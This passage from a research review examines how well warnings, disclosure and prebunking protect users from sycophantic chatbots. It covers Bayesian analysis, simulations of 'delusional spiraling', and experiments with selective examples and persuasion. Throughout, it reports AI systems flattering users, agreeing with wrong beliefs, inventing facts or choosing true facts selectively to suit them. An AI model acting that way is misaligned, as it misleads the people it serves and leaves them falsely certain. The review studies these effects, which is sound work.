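The woman might instead accept that she is as easy to flatter as anyone and still think the chatbot was right this time. The firefighter students reasoned similarly when they agreed the cases were invented but insisted the pattern was real. But no one has shown that this belief explains why warnings about sycophancy are weak, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure it.

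Researchers could ask users whether the chatbot would have sided with them even if they had been wrong. A user who thinks chatbots flatter only other people would probably answer no. If a user answers yes but is still just as sure that she behaved well, she has understood the warning and has other grounds for her belief.

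## How far should a warned user discount the AI's agreement?

An AI's agreement is good evidence if the AI rarely agrees with people who are wrong, and worthless if it agrees with everyone. A user who reads a sycophancy warning learns that her chatbot falls somewhere between these extremes, but not where, so she could believe the warning, reason perfectly and still end up too confident. Real people also often fail to correct for biases they know about.

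### What one agreement is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

odds after agreement = odds before × (rate of agreement with people who are right ÷ rate of agreement with people who are wrong)

Say the woman who left her friend out of the trip is 60% sure she treated him fairly. Her odds are 60:40, or 1.5. The chatbot agrees with 95% of people who are right, and she assumes it agrees with 30% of people who are wrong. Its agreement therefore multiplies her odds by 95/30, or about 3.2, which raises them to 4.75, or about 83% confidence.

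If the chatbot actually agrees with 85% of people who are wrong, the ratio is 1.12, and her confidence should rise only to 63%. She reasoned correctly, and the extra 20 points come entirely from using the wrong figure for how often the chatbot agrees with people who are wrong.

If a warning persuades her that the chatbot agrees with 60% of people who are wrong, she ends up 70% confident. That removes about three fifths of her excess confidence, which would be a good result for a one-sentence warning. But the warning in the banner experiment gave no rate, so someone who assumes 30% can fully believe the warning and remain 83% confident.

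The right discount also varies between models, so the same warning can't produce it for all of them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites research by Wang and colleagues in which seven families of models agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. If those rates applied to the quarrel, the woman should be 69% confident after the average family agrees with her, 75% after the least sycophantic does and 60% after the most sycophantic does.

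Disagreement from a sycophantic AI deserves much more attention than its agreement because it is more informative. In the example, the chatbot disagrees with 5% of people who are right and 15% of people who are wrong, so an objection should lower the woman's confidence from 60% to 33%. A user who responds to a warning by ignoring everything the chatbot writes will miss its rare objections.

### When the AI keeps agreeing

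A chatbot usually agrees more than once in a conversation. If each agreement is separate evidence, the user multiplies her odds by the same ratio each time. The table shows how confident she becomes, starting from 60%, under the three assumptions about how often the chatbot agrees with people who are wrong.

| Assumed rate | 1 agreement | 3 agreements | 5 agreements | 10 agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
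| 30% (her own guess) | 83% | 98% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 60% (after the warning) | 70% | 86% | 94% | 99% |
| 85% (the true rate) | 63% | 68% | 72% | 82% |

The warning removes about three fifths of her excess confidence after one agreement, about a fifth after five and almost none after ten. Even a small error in the assumed rate grows with repetition. A warning that looks useful in a test with a single reply could therefore do little in a long conversation.

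Even 82% is too high if the agreements are not independent. A chatbot that has taken the woman's side once will probably keep taking it, partly because its earlier replies are part of the conversation it is continuing. If the later agreements follow automatically from the first, they add no evidence, and her confidence should still be 63% after ten agreements.

### An ideal user who knows about sycophancy

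These examples give the user a fixed assumption about the chatbot. A better reasoner would revise that assumption as she noticed how often the chatbot agreed. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated such a user in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They wanted to find out whether she would be safe from "delusional spiraling", their term for when long conversations with a chatbot leave people dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs.

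Each simulated conversation concerns a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The user starts at 50%, and every round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts that bear on the question. Each has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth.
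3. The chatbot reports one fact. If it is being impartial, it picks one at random and reports it accurately. If it is being sycophantic, it gives whichever report will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, and invents one if necessary.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The sycophancy rate, written π, is the probability that the chatbot is sycophantic in a given round. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the false answer at any point.

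They began with a naive user, who takes every report to be impartial. Each report multiplies her odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other, so she becomes 99% confident in the false answer once she has heard twelve more reports for it than for the true one. The chatbot isn't trying to convince her of anything, but it supports an opinion she happens to voice early on, which makes her more likely to voice it again and get more support. False certainty was very rare with an impartial chatbot. It was already significantly more common at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 half of the users reached it, because the chatbot confirmed whatever they had happened to say first.

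Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled fewer naive users at every rate, so invented facts alone did not explain the effect.

The informed user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its reports. She doesn't know the sycophancy rate, π, so she starts by treating every rate as equally likely, then infers both the rate and the answer to the question from the reports she receives. This is about as much as any warning could achieve. False certainty was much rarer among informed users than among naive users at every sycophancy rate.

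But it remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, it declined, because the user can tell when a chatbot agrees nearly all the time and stops relying on it. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is honest often enough that the user has good reason to keep listening. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a known result in economics, in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's whole strategy.

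The remaining risk is small in absolute terms. A standard result in probability shows that a user who starts out 50% sure and has the right model of the chatbot can become 99% sure of the false answer in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues respond that even very small increases matter when a billion people use chatbots.

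Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe that he lived in a false universe, and Allan Brooks believed that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both began to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but continued to spiral. Two cases can't show how often suspicion helps, since people whose doubts stopped them early are unlikely to make the news.

### True facts can mislead more than invented ones

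Chandra and colleagues then restricted the sycophantic chatbot to true facts, as a developer might by making it cite sources. It could still choose the fact that best supported the user's opinion. Naive users became falsely certain less often with this chatbot than with one that could invent things, but still more often than with an impartial one, even at π = 0.1.

The truthful chatbot was more dangerous to informed users than the inventing one. It raised their rate of false certainty above the impartial level whenever π was 0.2 or more, including at the high rates where they had recognized what the inventing chatbot was doing. The researchers suspect that selection among true facts is harder to detect than invention.

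The simulation's settings support this explanation. At π = 1, a chatbot that invents facts supports the user's opinion in every round. A truthful one can do so only if at least one of its two facts supports that opinion, which happens in 84% of rounds when she voices the true answer and 64% when she voices the false one. An impartial chatbot would support her in 60% and 40% of rounds, respectively. The truthful sycophant therefore contradicts her fairly often, much as an honest adviser would, and its support is still weak evidence that she is right, so she can't ignore it.

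Developers are working to reduce invented claims. If they succeed without reducing sycophancy, fewer people will be misled overall, but people who know about sycophancy will find it harder to spot. The simulation also fits the political experiments, in which agreement moved people's views more clearly when the chatbot gave facts.

The exact range of dangerous rates should not be taken literally because Chandra and colleagues chose their settings arbitrarily, although they report that the overall pattern does not depend on them much. They cite research by Fanous and colleagues to suggest that π is 50% to 70% for leading models. But according to *A Rational Analysis*, Fanous and colleagues found sycophantic behavior in 58.2% of cases and a change from a correct to an incorrect answer in only 14.7%. Neither figure measures exactly what π represents.

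### Users who subtract the bias

Conlon and Schwardmann offer a more optimistic model to explain why an ordinary sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together in their experiment. In this model, the chatbot estimates some quantity and then shifts the estimate toward the user's side. A user who knows the average size of the shift can subtract it and recover the original estimate.

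Suppose one person expects a tax bill of $12,000 and another expects $8,000. The chatbot calculates $10,000, but it tells the first person $11,000 and the second $9,000. If both expect a shift of $1,000, both work out that the chatbot's real estimate is $10,000. If they give that estimate the same weight as their own, they settle on $11,000 and $9,000, and the gap between them falls from $4,000 to $2,000. The general formula is:

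change in gap = w × [2 × (actual shift − expected shift) − original gap]

Here w is the weight users give to the chatbot's estimate (one half in the example). When users anticipate the shift correctly, its size drops out of the formula, so a very sycophantic chatbot does no more harm than a slightly sycophantic one.

Even users who expect no shift can benefit. In the tax example, they would settle on $11,500 and $8,500, still closer together than where they started. The chatbot pushes people apart only if its shift exceeds what they expect by more than half the original gap, or $2,000 here. If the excess is exactly $2,000, the gap stays the same, which is roughly what happened in the experiment when the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic than usual.

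In this model, a warning helps only people who underestimate the shift. Someone who already expects the right amount of shift will overcorrect if a banner leads them to discount the chatbot's estimate further.

### Why the models reach different conclusions

The most important difference is whether sycophancy preserves the chatbot's information. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot adds a shift to its estimate, so a user can subtract the expected shift and recover the estimate, with some uncertainty about the exact amount. A chatbot that only says whether it agrees, or that chooses which fact to mention, loses information that no user can recover. If it agrees with 95% of people who are right and 85% of people who are wrong, the woman can learn almost nothing from its agreement, even if she knows those rates exactly.

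The users also start with different knowledge. Conlon and Schwardmann's user knows the average shift before the conversation, perhaps from long experience with chatbots. Chandra and colleagues' informed user has to estimate the sycophancy rate from the same replies she uses to answer her question, so an unlucky run of replies can mislead her about both. Her conversation also lasts 100 rounds, and each reply affects the opinion she states next, whereas the tax example involves one message and no such feedback.

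Finally, the models measure different outcomes. Conlon and Schwardmann look at the average gap between two groups, while Chandra and colleagues count rare extreme cases. Both could be right about the same population if most people's judgments improve slightly and a few people become certain of something false.

The more hopeful model is of little use to the woman because it depends on the chatbot having independent information. The chatbot has very little such information about her quarrel, so the weight w should be close to zero and she should stay near 60%.

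Both models also treat the chatbot's bias as fixed. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) argue that it may depend on which answers users check. In their model, users check some of the AI's answers, and the company wants the AI to look as reliable to them as it advertised. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company's best policy is to make some answers sycophantic, even though it gains nothing from agreement itself. If they check all answers equally often, its best policy is to exaggerate away from what users believe. No pattern of checking makes complete honesty the best policy.

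This theoretical result about incentives does not show that companies design their AIs this way, but it suggests that a discount users learned from experience could become wrong once they change how they check answers. In the model, the amount of sycophancy also depends on how reliable the AI is in a given subject, so the right discount for tax questions might be wrong for medical ones.

### A puzzle that users rarely solved

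Few experiments have tested how people learn from an AI that selects its evidence to suit them. In *A Rational Analysis*, Batista and Griffiths combine a mathematical argument with one such test. They consider a user who forms a hypothesis from initial evidence and tells the chatbot her hypothesis. An unbiased chatbot would respond with new examples from the world, while a sycophantic one responds with examples the hypothesis predicts. If the user mistakes these for examples from the world, she becomes more confident in her hypothesis, although they contain no new information about the truth.

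Suppose the initial evidence leaves everyone 60% confident in hypothesis A and 40% confident in hypothesis B. Out of 100 users, about 60 will tell the chatbot A and 40 will tell it B, and it will give each user examples that support the hypothesis they stated. Average confidence in A is still 60%, so users as a whole have learned nothing. But the first group is now surer of A and the second surer of B, so most users feel they have learned something.

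To test this, the researchers recruited 557 people to play a version of a puzzle from 1960, in which players try to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but most people first guess a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, players stated their guess and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100. After each of the first two rounds, GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence, and the researchers varied how it chose that sequence.

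| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The random sequences worked best because they often didn't fit the player's narrow rule. A player who had guessed "goes up by two" saw 8-10-12 as confirmation, although it fits the real rule equally well. The chatbot misled people by its choice of which valid sequences to show, which is the same problem as in the simulation with true facts.

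The contrast between the ordinary chatbot and random sequences is large and statistically clear, but other comparisons are less certain. The difference in discovery between sequences that fit the guess and those that contradicted it was not significant. Batista and Griffiths also call the ordinary chatbot statistically equivalent to the one that always fit the guess, but they allowed for a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, which is more than either group's discovery rate. More players in the random group dropped out before their last confidence rating, though not enough to explain a 62-point difference.

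A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to make players feel intelligent and correct, and 11.8% of players found the rule. That is twice the rate for the ordinary chatbot, but with about 100 people per group, the difference could easily be chance. There is no sign that praise did more harm than the ordinary chatbot's choice of examples.

Nobody in this experiment received a warning. A player who knew that the chatbot was choosing sequences to fit her guess should have given those sequences no weight, and her confidence would not have risen. But discounting them would not have helped her find the rule, because she would still have had only 2-4-6 to go on and needed a sequence that could have proved her guess wrong.

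### Correcting for a bias one knows about

All these models assume that people can apply a discount once they know how large it should be. In a 1994 review, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argued that people must also notice the unwanted influence, want to correct it, know its direction, and have enough control over their judgment to make the adjustment. A sycophancy warning helps people notice the influence and gives its direction, but not its size.

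In a passage quoted by Econlib (2010), Wilson and Brekke report that in the research they reviewed, making people aware of a bias sometimes removed it, sometimes led them to correct too little or too much, and sometimes did nothing. For example, people who have just been thinking about kindness tend to rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. When they realize that something arbitrary made them think about kindness, they often overcorrect and rate the stranger as less kind than they would have without the prompt.

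A warned chatbot user could overcorrect in the same way and drop below the 60% she started with. Econlib suggests that an economist might see a mix of undercorrection and overcorrection as a sign of rationality, presumably because the errors could cancel out on average. Conlon and Schwardmann's model requires accuracy only on average. But errors that cancel out across a population still leave individual users too sure or not sure enough.

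An unpublished experiment by Cain and Moore shows how weak a warning about the direction of a bias can be. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports that 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, with prizes for accuracy. Before each answer, they considered a suggested number that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some then read that the suggestion came from someone trying to make them answer too high, and some read the same warning about answering too low. Others read that the suggestion was random, or only that its source "may have been trying" to influence them one way or another.

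The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the notices made no significant difference. The experiment had eight combinations of suggestion and notice, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the students had a clear reason to adjust in a known direction and could earn money by doing so. The vaguest notice was also worded very much like an AI disclaimer.

### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

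People have long had to decide how far to trust advisers who benefit from a particular answer, such as doctors with ties to drug companies. Regulators often require these advisers to disclose the conflict. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested whether disclosure helps the people who receive the advice.

The experiment Cain describes involved 147 students and six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion, and earned more the closer their own estimate was. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high, and only some estimators learned of this conflict.

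| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average distance between suggestion and estimate | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Average error in the estimate | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure made the advice worse, perhaps because advisers felt it was acceptable to mislead a warned estimator, or because they exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. Compared with advisers paid for accuracy, those who disclosed a conflict gave suggestions almost $8 higher, but estimators discounted them by only about $4 more. The estimators' errors were significantly larger with disclosure than without it.

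The claim that they discounted too little is less certain than these figures suggest. Everyone tended to underestimate the value of the jars, which averaged $18.16. Estimators who read the disclosure were therefore almost exactly right on average, and their errors grew because their estimates were more scattered. The extra discounting due to disclosure was also not statistically significant.

A second experiment, with 261 people, largely fixed these problems. Participants estimated the sale prices of real houses, about which they were better informed, and kept the same adviser for four rounds. Advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. This time the disclosure led to significant discounting, which tended to make the estimates more accurate. But when advisers with a conflict had to disclose it, their average suggestion rose from about $236,000 to $255,000, and the overall effect on earnings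 was similar to the first experiment's.

Much of the harm came from the advisers' response to disclosure, which *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) investigated further. A banner above a chat doesn't change the chatbot's answers. The comparison with human advisers is therefore too pessimistic in one respect, since even a weak discount is an improvement when the advice stays the same.

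Another harmful effect of disclosure probably also matters less with chatbots. In later work by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decline privately. Chatbot users can always do that, although someone who feels close to a chatbot may still not want to seem distrustful.

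Other researchers have found that disclosure can work. Cain and Banker (2020) report in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that Koch and Schmidt found disclosure reduced bias when people got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found a benefit when people could punish bad advice, and Sah found one when professional norms required advisers to put clients first.

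Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to identify. Koch and Schmidt's advisers, for example, knew the true value to within a narrow range, so feedback often exposed a suggestion outside that range as a lie. Real advisers are more often biased without knowing it, and their advice is usually defensible. Cain led the original experiments, so this is one side's view of the dispute. But Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also found that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse when advisers have reputations to protect. They add that disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

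The conditions that helped in the favorable experiments are mostly missing when someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel. Any single agreement might be deserved, so it doesn't show that the chatbot is biased. The woman is also unlikely to get clear feedback. Her friend's continued anger wouldn't prove that she treated him unfairly, and she may never find out how often the chatbot would have agreed with her if she had been unfair.

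## When do forewarning and prebunking protect people from AI influence?

Warnings about AI seem to work best when they give people a reason to think the chatbot is working against them. In two studies from 2026, such warnings made chatbots that argued with their users less persuasive. Warnings have done little against sycophantic chatbots, perhaps because these give users nothing to argue with. But the contrast looks larger in percentages than in points, where one of the successful warnings had about the same effect as the sycophancy banner. Prebunking, which also gives people answers to false claims in advance, reduces belief in the specific claims it addresses, but there is little evidence yet that it helps against sycophancy.

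### Warning people that an AI may try to persuade them

Forewarning means telling people that someone may try to change their minds. The idea draws on persuasion knowledge theory, which holds that people resist a message once they recognize that its source is trying to persuade them. For example, a customer trusts a salesperson's compliment on a jacket less after remembering that the salesperson earns a commission.

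Orchinik and Rand applied this idea to chatbots in the experiments where a warning cut attitude change by about half. The warning was a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound persuasive without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to manipulate people, and may emphasize one side of an issue.

In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which relied on either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 talked with Grok 4.5 about one of fifteen political questions, such as whether to raise the federal minimum wage. People rated their views from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The AI argued for a higher rating if they started below 40 and for a lower one if they started above 60. For people in between, the researchers chose the direction at random.

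The warning reduced the shift toward the AI's side by 1.81 points in the first experiment and 3.23 points in the second, although the second result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some people in the second experiment also learned which answer the AI had instructions to promote. This more specific warning reduced the shift by 3.50 points, which was not significantly better than the less specific warning.

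The 48% figure is the average percentage reduction across 32 comparisons, which split the experiments by topic, style of argument and type of warning. Orchinik and Rand also averaged the reductions in points and got 2.06, with an interval from 0.73 to 3.40. A reduction of 2.06 points is only about a quarter of the 8.42 points that people who saw no warning moved on average. The two averages differ because they weight the comparisons differently.

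The percentage may be somewhat too high because each topic in the second experiment had only about 27 people per group. If the people without a warning happened to move a lot on one topic, the percentage reduction for that topic would look large and precise, so it would count for more in the average.

Another problem could make the warning look less effective than it was. The AI nearly always argued toward the other end of the scale, so anyone whose answer moved back toward the middle for unrelated reasons counted as persuaded. If that happened often, the AI's real influence was smaller than 8.42 points, and the warning removed a larger share of it. A reasonable estimate is that the warning removed between a quarter and a half of the influence.

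### Telling people that the AI is biased against their party

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested warnings about a particular bias. They recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with mainstream academic economists on at least one of six points, for example by believing that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then had three rounds to persuade each person of the economists' view, and was told to be as persuasive as possible without making up evidence.

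Before the conversation, one group saw no message. A second read that AI systems may still be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth." A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the views of the party opposing their own. The last group read the third group's message with added details about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, such as his political donations, and saw a photo of him with a politician from the opposing party, either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

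Among people who read no message, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points among those who read the shorter message about party bias and by 0.86 points among those who read the longer one, so the messages reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%, respectively. Without a message, 34.4% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who read the longer message.

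The notice that mentioned bias without giving its direction had no detectable effect on persuasion. Compared with no message, it reduced persuasion by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from about −0.10 to +0.13. This rules out a benefit of 0.15, the threshold Ibrahim and colleagues chose for their banners. This negative result is firmer than theirs for the sycophancy warning, and the notice closely resembles those AI companies already use.

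Naming the direction of the bias mattered in this experiment but not in Orchinik and Rand's. A likely explanation is that their general warning already described an AI with a motive, and people could tell which side it was on as soon as it started arguing. The undirected notice about ChatGPT mentioned neither a motive nor a side. A sycophancy warning does name the side the AI favors, which is the user's own.

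The party-bias messages also had drawbacks. ChatGPT was giving people information that mainstream economists consider accurate, so those who resisted it were more likely to keep a misconception. The messages also made people less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again (d = −0.20 for the longer message), and people who stop doing so may be left with AI that agrees with them.

### Do warnings work by making people argue?

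These results may occur because a warning prompts people to look for counterarguments. This would help much more against an AI that disagrees with them than against one that agrees, because people already have reasons for their own view.

A warning might give the woman who left her friend out of the trip reason to doubt a chatbot that told her she had treated him badly. She could then reply that she had been exhausted and that he complained throughout their last trip. If the chatbot instead told her that she did nothing wrong, she would have to make her friend's case to argue back. She may not know what he would say, and she has little wish to argue his side.

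DiGiuseppe and Robison searched their transcripts for three ways in which people might resist a chatbot they thought was biased: putting less effort into the conversation, dismissing what it said, or arguing with it. They measured effort by how much people wrote. They also had a second AI model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which person was more dismissive or more argumentative. Each transcript went through about 30 comparisons, from which a statistical model calculated a score, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses.

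People who had read the longer message about party bias wrote more and argued more, and showed little sign of disengaging or becoming more dismissive. This fits the explanation that arguing protected them, but doesn't show that it did. The researchers randomly assigned which message people read, but not whether they argued, and people who are unconvinced for some other reason also tend to argue. The shorter message reduced persuasion almost as much, yet the researchers highlight more argumentative replies only for the longer one.

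Recognizing a chatbot's bias does not seem to be enough to protect people from its influence. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment in which about half of the people who used a politically biased chatbot correctly identified it as biased afterward, but it had influenced them as much as the other users. The biased chatbot framed issues differently from a neutral one, for instance by emphasizing security and defense, but did not use persuasion techniques more often. People may find it hard to rebut a choice of emphasis even when they notice it.

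Shopping experiments have had similar results. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which fewer than a quarter of people noticed that an AI was steering them toward sponsored products, and explicit "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce its influence. In another, people who noticed the steering still often chose the promoted product.

The explanation also fits the failure of warnings about biased autocomplete. Many people had reason to object to the AI's position, but they were finishing their own sentences rather than replying to an opponent, so they had no natural opportunity to argue.

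A simpler explanation is that warnings make people give an AI's arguments somewhat less weight, whichever side it takes. Warnings would then appear to work better against persuasive chatbots because there is more influence to remove.

### The same results in points

The table converts each result to points out of 100 on the scale people used, so that the studies can be compared. Positive numbers mean the message reduced the AI's influence. The figures for the two sycophancy banners assume a standard deviation of about 1.7 points on the 7-point scale, based on the similar experiment by Cheng and colleagues.

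| Message | What the AI did | Reduction in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can be prompted to persuade | Argued against the user's view | 2.1 | 0.7 to 3.4 |
| AI may be biased | Argued against a misconception | 0.7 | −3.7 to 5.0 |
| ChatGPT leans toward the other party | Argued against a misconception | 6.7 | 2.4 to 11.0 |
| The same, with details about Altman | Argued against a misconception | 8.6 | 4.3 to 12.8 |
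| AI may agree even when you are wrong | Took the user's side in a quarrel | 2.3 | −0.9 to 5.4 |
| The same, with a statement about harm | Took the user's side in a quarrel | 2.6 | −0.6 to 5.7 |

The sycophancy warning's estimated benefit is slightly larger than that of Orchinik and Rand's warning. The studies reached opposite headline conclusions because only Orchinik and Rand's interval excludes zero. Their estimate was more precise because they compared more people and measured opinions before the chat as well as after it.

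The messages about party bias reduced persuasion by more points, but ChatGPT had moved people by 30 points out of 100 in that experiment, so there was much more influence to remove.

The results are also closer than they first appear when measured as a share of the AI's influence. The party-bias messages removed about a quarter of that influence, and Orchinik and Rand's warning removed between a quarter and a half. The sycophancy warning removed perhaps 13% to 25% of agreement's effect on how right people felt. That estimate is very uncertain and the true figure could be zero, but it means there may be no difference between the two kinds of AI for the counterargument hypothesis to explain.

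The best evidence for a real difference is the null result for warning labels in Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), as cited by Ibrahim and colleagues. That experiment concerned political discussions, so it is more comparable to Orchinik and Rand's than an experiment about a quarrel between friends. But the labels probably had little influence to reduce, so the null result is weak evidence unless the experiment could detect a change of one or two points.

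### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could randomly assign each participant to a chatbot that agrees with their opinion, disagrees or stays neutral, and to a warning or no warning. Participants would rate their confidence in the opinion before and after talking to the chatbot. Everyone who got a warning would read the same words, perhaps that the chatbot may favor one side whatever the evidence shows.

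If warnings work by prompting counterarguments, the warning should reduce the disagreeing chatbot's influence much more than the agreeing one's, and the transcripts should show that warned people argue more, but only with the disagreeing chatbot. If warnings instead lead people to give the AI less weight, the warning should remove about the same share of influence from both. The researchers could test the mechanism more directly by asking some people, without warning them, to write down an objection after every reply.

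The two chatbots would need to present the same number of facts, because facts seem to account for much of agreement's effect on political views. The participants should also start with moderate opinions. Someone who is 95% sure can become at most 5 points surer but up to 95 points less sure, so the agreeing chatbot would seem to have little effect, whether or not the warning worked.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose the warning reduces the disagreeing chatbot's influence by 0.10 standard deviations and has no effect on the agreeing one's. If people's answers before and after the chat correlate strongly, at 0.8, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each of the four main groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they asked for opinions only after the chat, they would need about 3,100 per group.

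Orchinik and Rand's data allow a small version of this test. People who started between 40 and 60 were equally likely to get an AI that argued for a higher or a lower rating. If someone started at 58, an AI arguing for a higher rating reinforced a slight leaning. The researchers could check whether the warning helped people less when the AI reinforced their leaning than when it argued against it, although leanings this weak are a poor substitute for firm opinions.

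*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports an experiment that varied both an AI's sycophancy and the bias of the information it provided about ranked-choice voting. Future studies of forewarning could also build on this experiment by adding a warning. Few people have strong opinions about ranked-choice voting, so their views could shift in either direction.

### From forewarning to inoculation

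CREST's *A psychological vaccine against misinformation* describes inoculation, the theory behind prebunking, as both forewarning people that someone may try to manipulate them and giving them arguments they can use when it happens. Every message in the table above provides the warning but few or no arguments.

The psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation theory in 1961, by analogy with vaccines. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) explains its two mechanisms. The first is threat, in which people realize that their view is open to attack. The second is refutational preemption, in which they work out answers to a weak form of the attack before they meet the full version.

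McGuire distinguished inoculation from a supportive defense, which gives people more reasons for what they already believe. For someone who thinks vaccines are safe, a supportive defense would provide more evidence of their safety. An inoculation would present a misleading claim, such as that a long list of possible side effects proves a vaccine is dangerous, and explain what is wrong with it. McGuire found that supportive defenses gave weaker protection. Komissarov also cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which found that inoculation can protect people against arguments it did not cover.

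More recent programs often teach people to recognize manipulation techniques instead of particular claims. In the online game *Bad News*, players produce misinformation themselves. In another project, researchers used YouTube ads to show about 5.4 million users 90-second videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false dichotomies. Viewers became better at identifying the techniques, and each view cost about five cents.

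Sycophancy is an unusual target for inoculation because it reinforces existing beliefs, whereas McGuire wanted to protect them from attack. A sycophantic chatbot's agreement resembles a supportive defense, since it gives the woman more reasons for her view of the trip without exposing that view to criticism.

If McGuire's finding applies here, her new confidence may be fragile when her friend finally gives his side. Experiments on belief perseverance suggest that it could instead persist, since people who had explained a false pattern went on believing it after learning that their evidence was worthless. But nobody in those experiments argued the opposite view to them.

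Prebunking against sycophancy would also have to make people feel that their judgment is at risk when nobody is attacking them. One way would be to show them two accounts of the same quarrel, one from each person involved, with the same chatbot telling each person that they did nothing wrong, as the models in *ELEPHANT* did in 48% of pairs. This small, harmless dose of sycophancy would be harder to dismiss than a statement that the AI "may" agree. Users could then practice countering the effect by describing a quarrel of their own from the other person's side.

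### Better judgment or more suspicion

A prebunking message can lower belief in false claims without helping people tell them from true ones. Suppose a reader rates true headlines 6 out of 10 for accuracy and false ones 4. If prebunking lowers the ratings to 5 and 3, the gap is still 2 points, and the reader has only become more suspicious of all headlines. If it lowers only the rating for false headlines, to 3, the gap grows to 3 points and the reader's discernment has improved. Studies that measure only belief in false claims cannot distinguish these outcomes.

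The largest body of evidence suggests that inoculation improves discernment without making people distrust everything. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people that found this. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 meta-analysis by van der Linden, Simchon and Lewandowsky that reached a similar conclusion, possibly from some of the same experiments. Van der Linden and Lewandowsky are leading proponents of prebunking, so an analysis by skeptics would be a useful check.

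Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe less encouraging results from five studies with 7,286 people. Inoculation against emotional manipulation made people better at recognizing it, but not at telling true claims from false ones unless the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. Recognizing a technique and judging a claim are separate skills, because a message can be true or false whatever its emotional tone.

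Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024) found in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources* that inoculation led people to avoid unreliable sources but failed to neutralize the misinformation itself. As with the sycophancy banner, a message about the source seems to have affected people's willingness to use the source more than their response to its content.

The distinction between discernment and suspicion matters for chatbots because most of what they say is not flattery. A discerning person would ignore a chatbot's praise but keep its correct answer about a tax form. The messages about party bias led people to resist accurate information, which looks more like suspicion. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, but they chose questions with reasonable arguments on both sides and did not test whether their warning would also make people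 reject an AI's correction of a factual mistake.

### Prebunking written by AI

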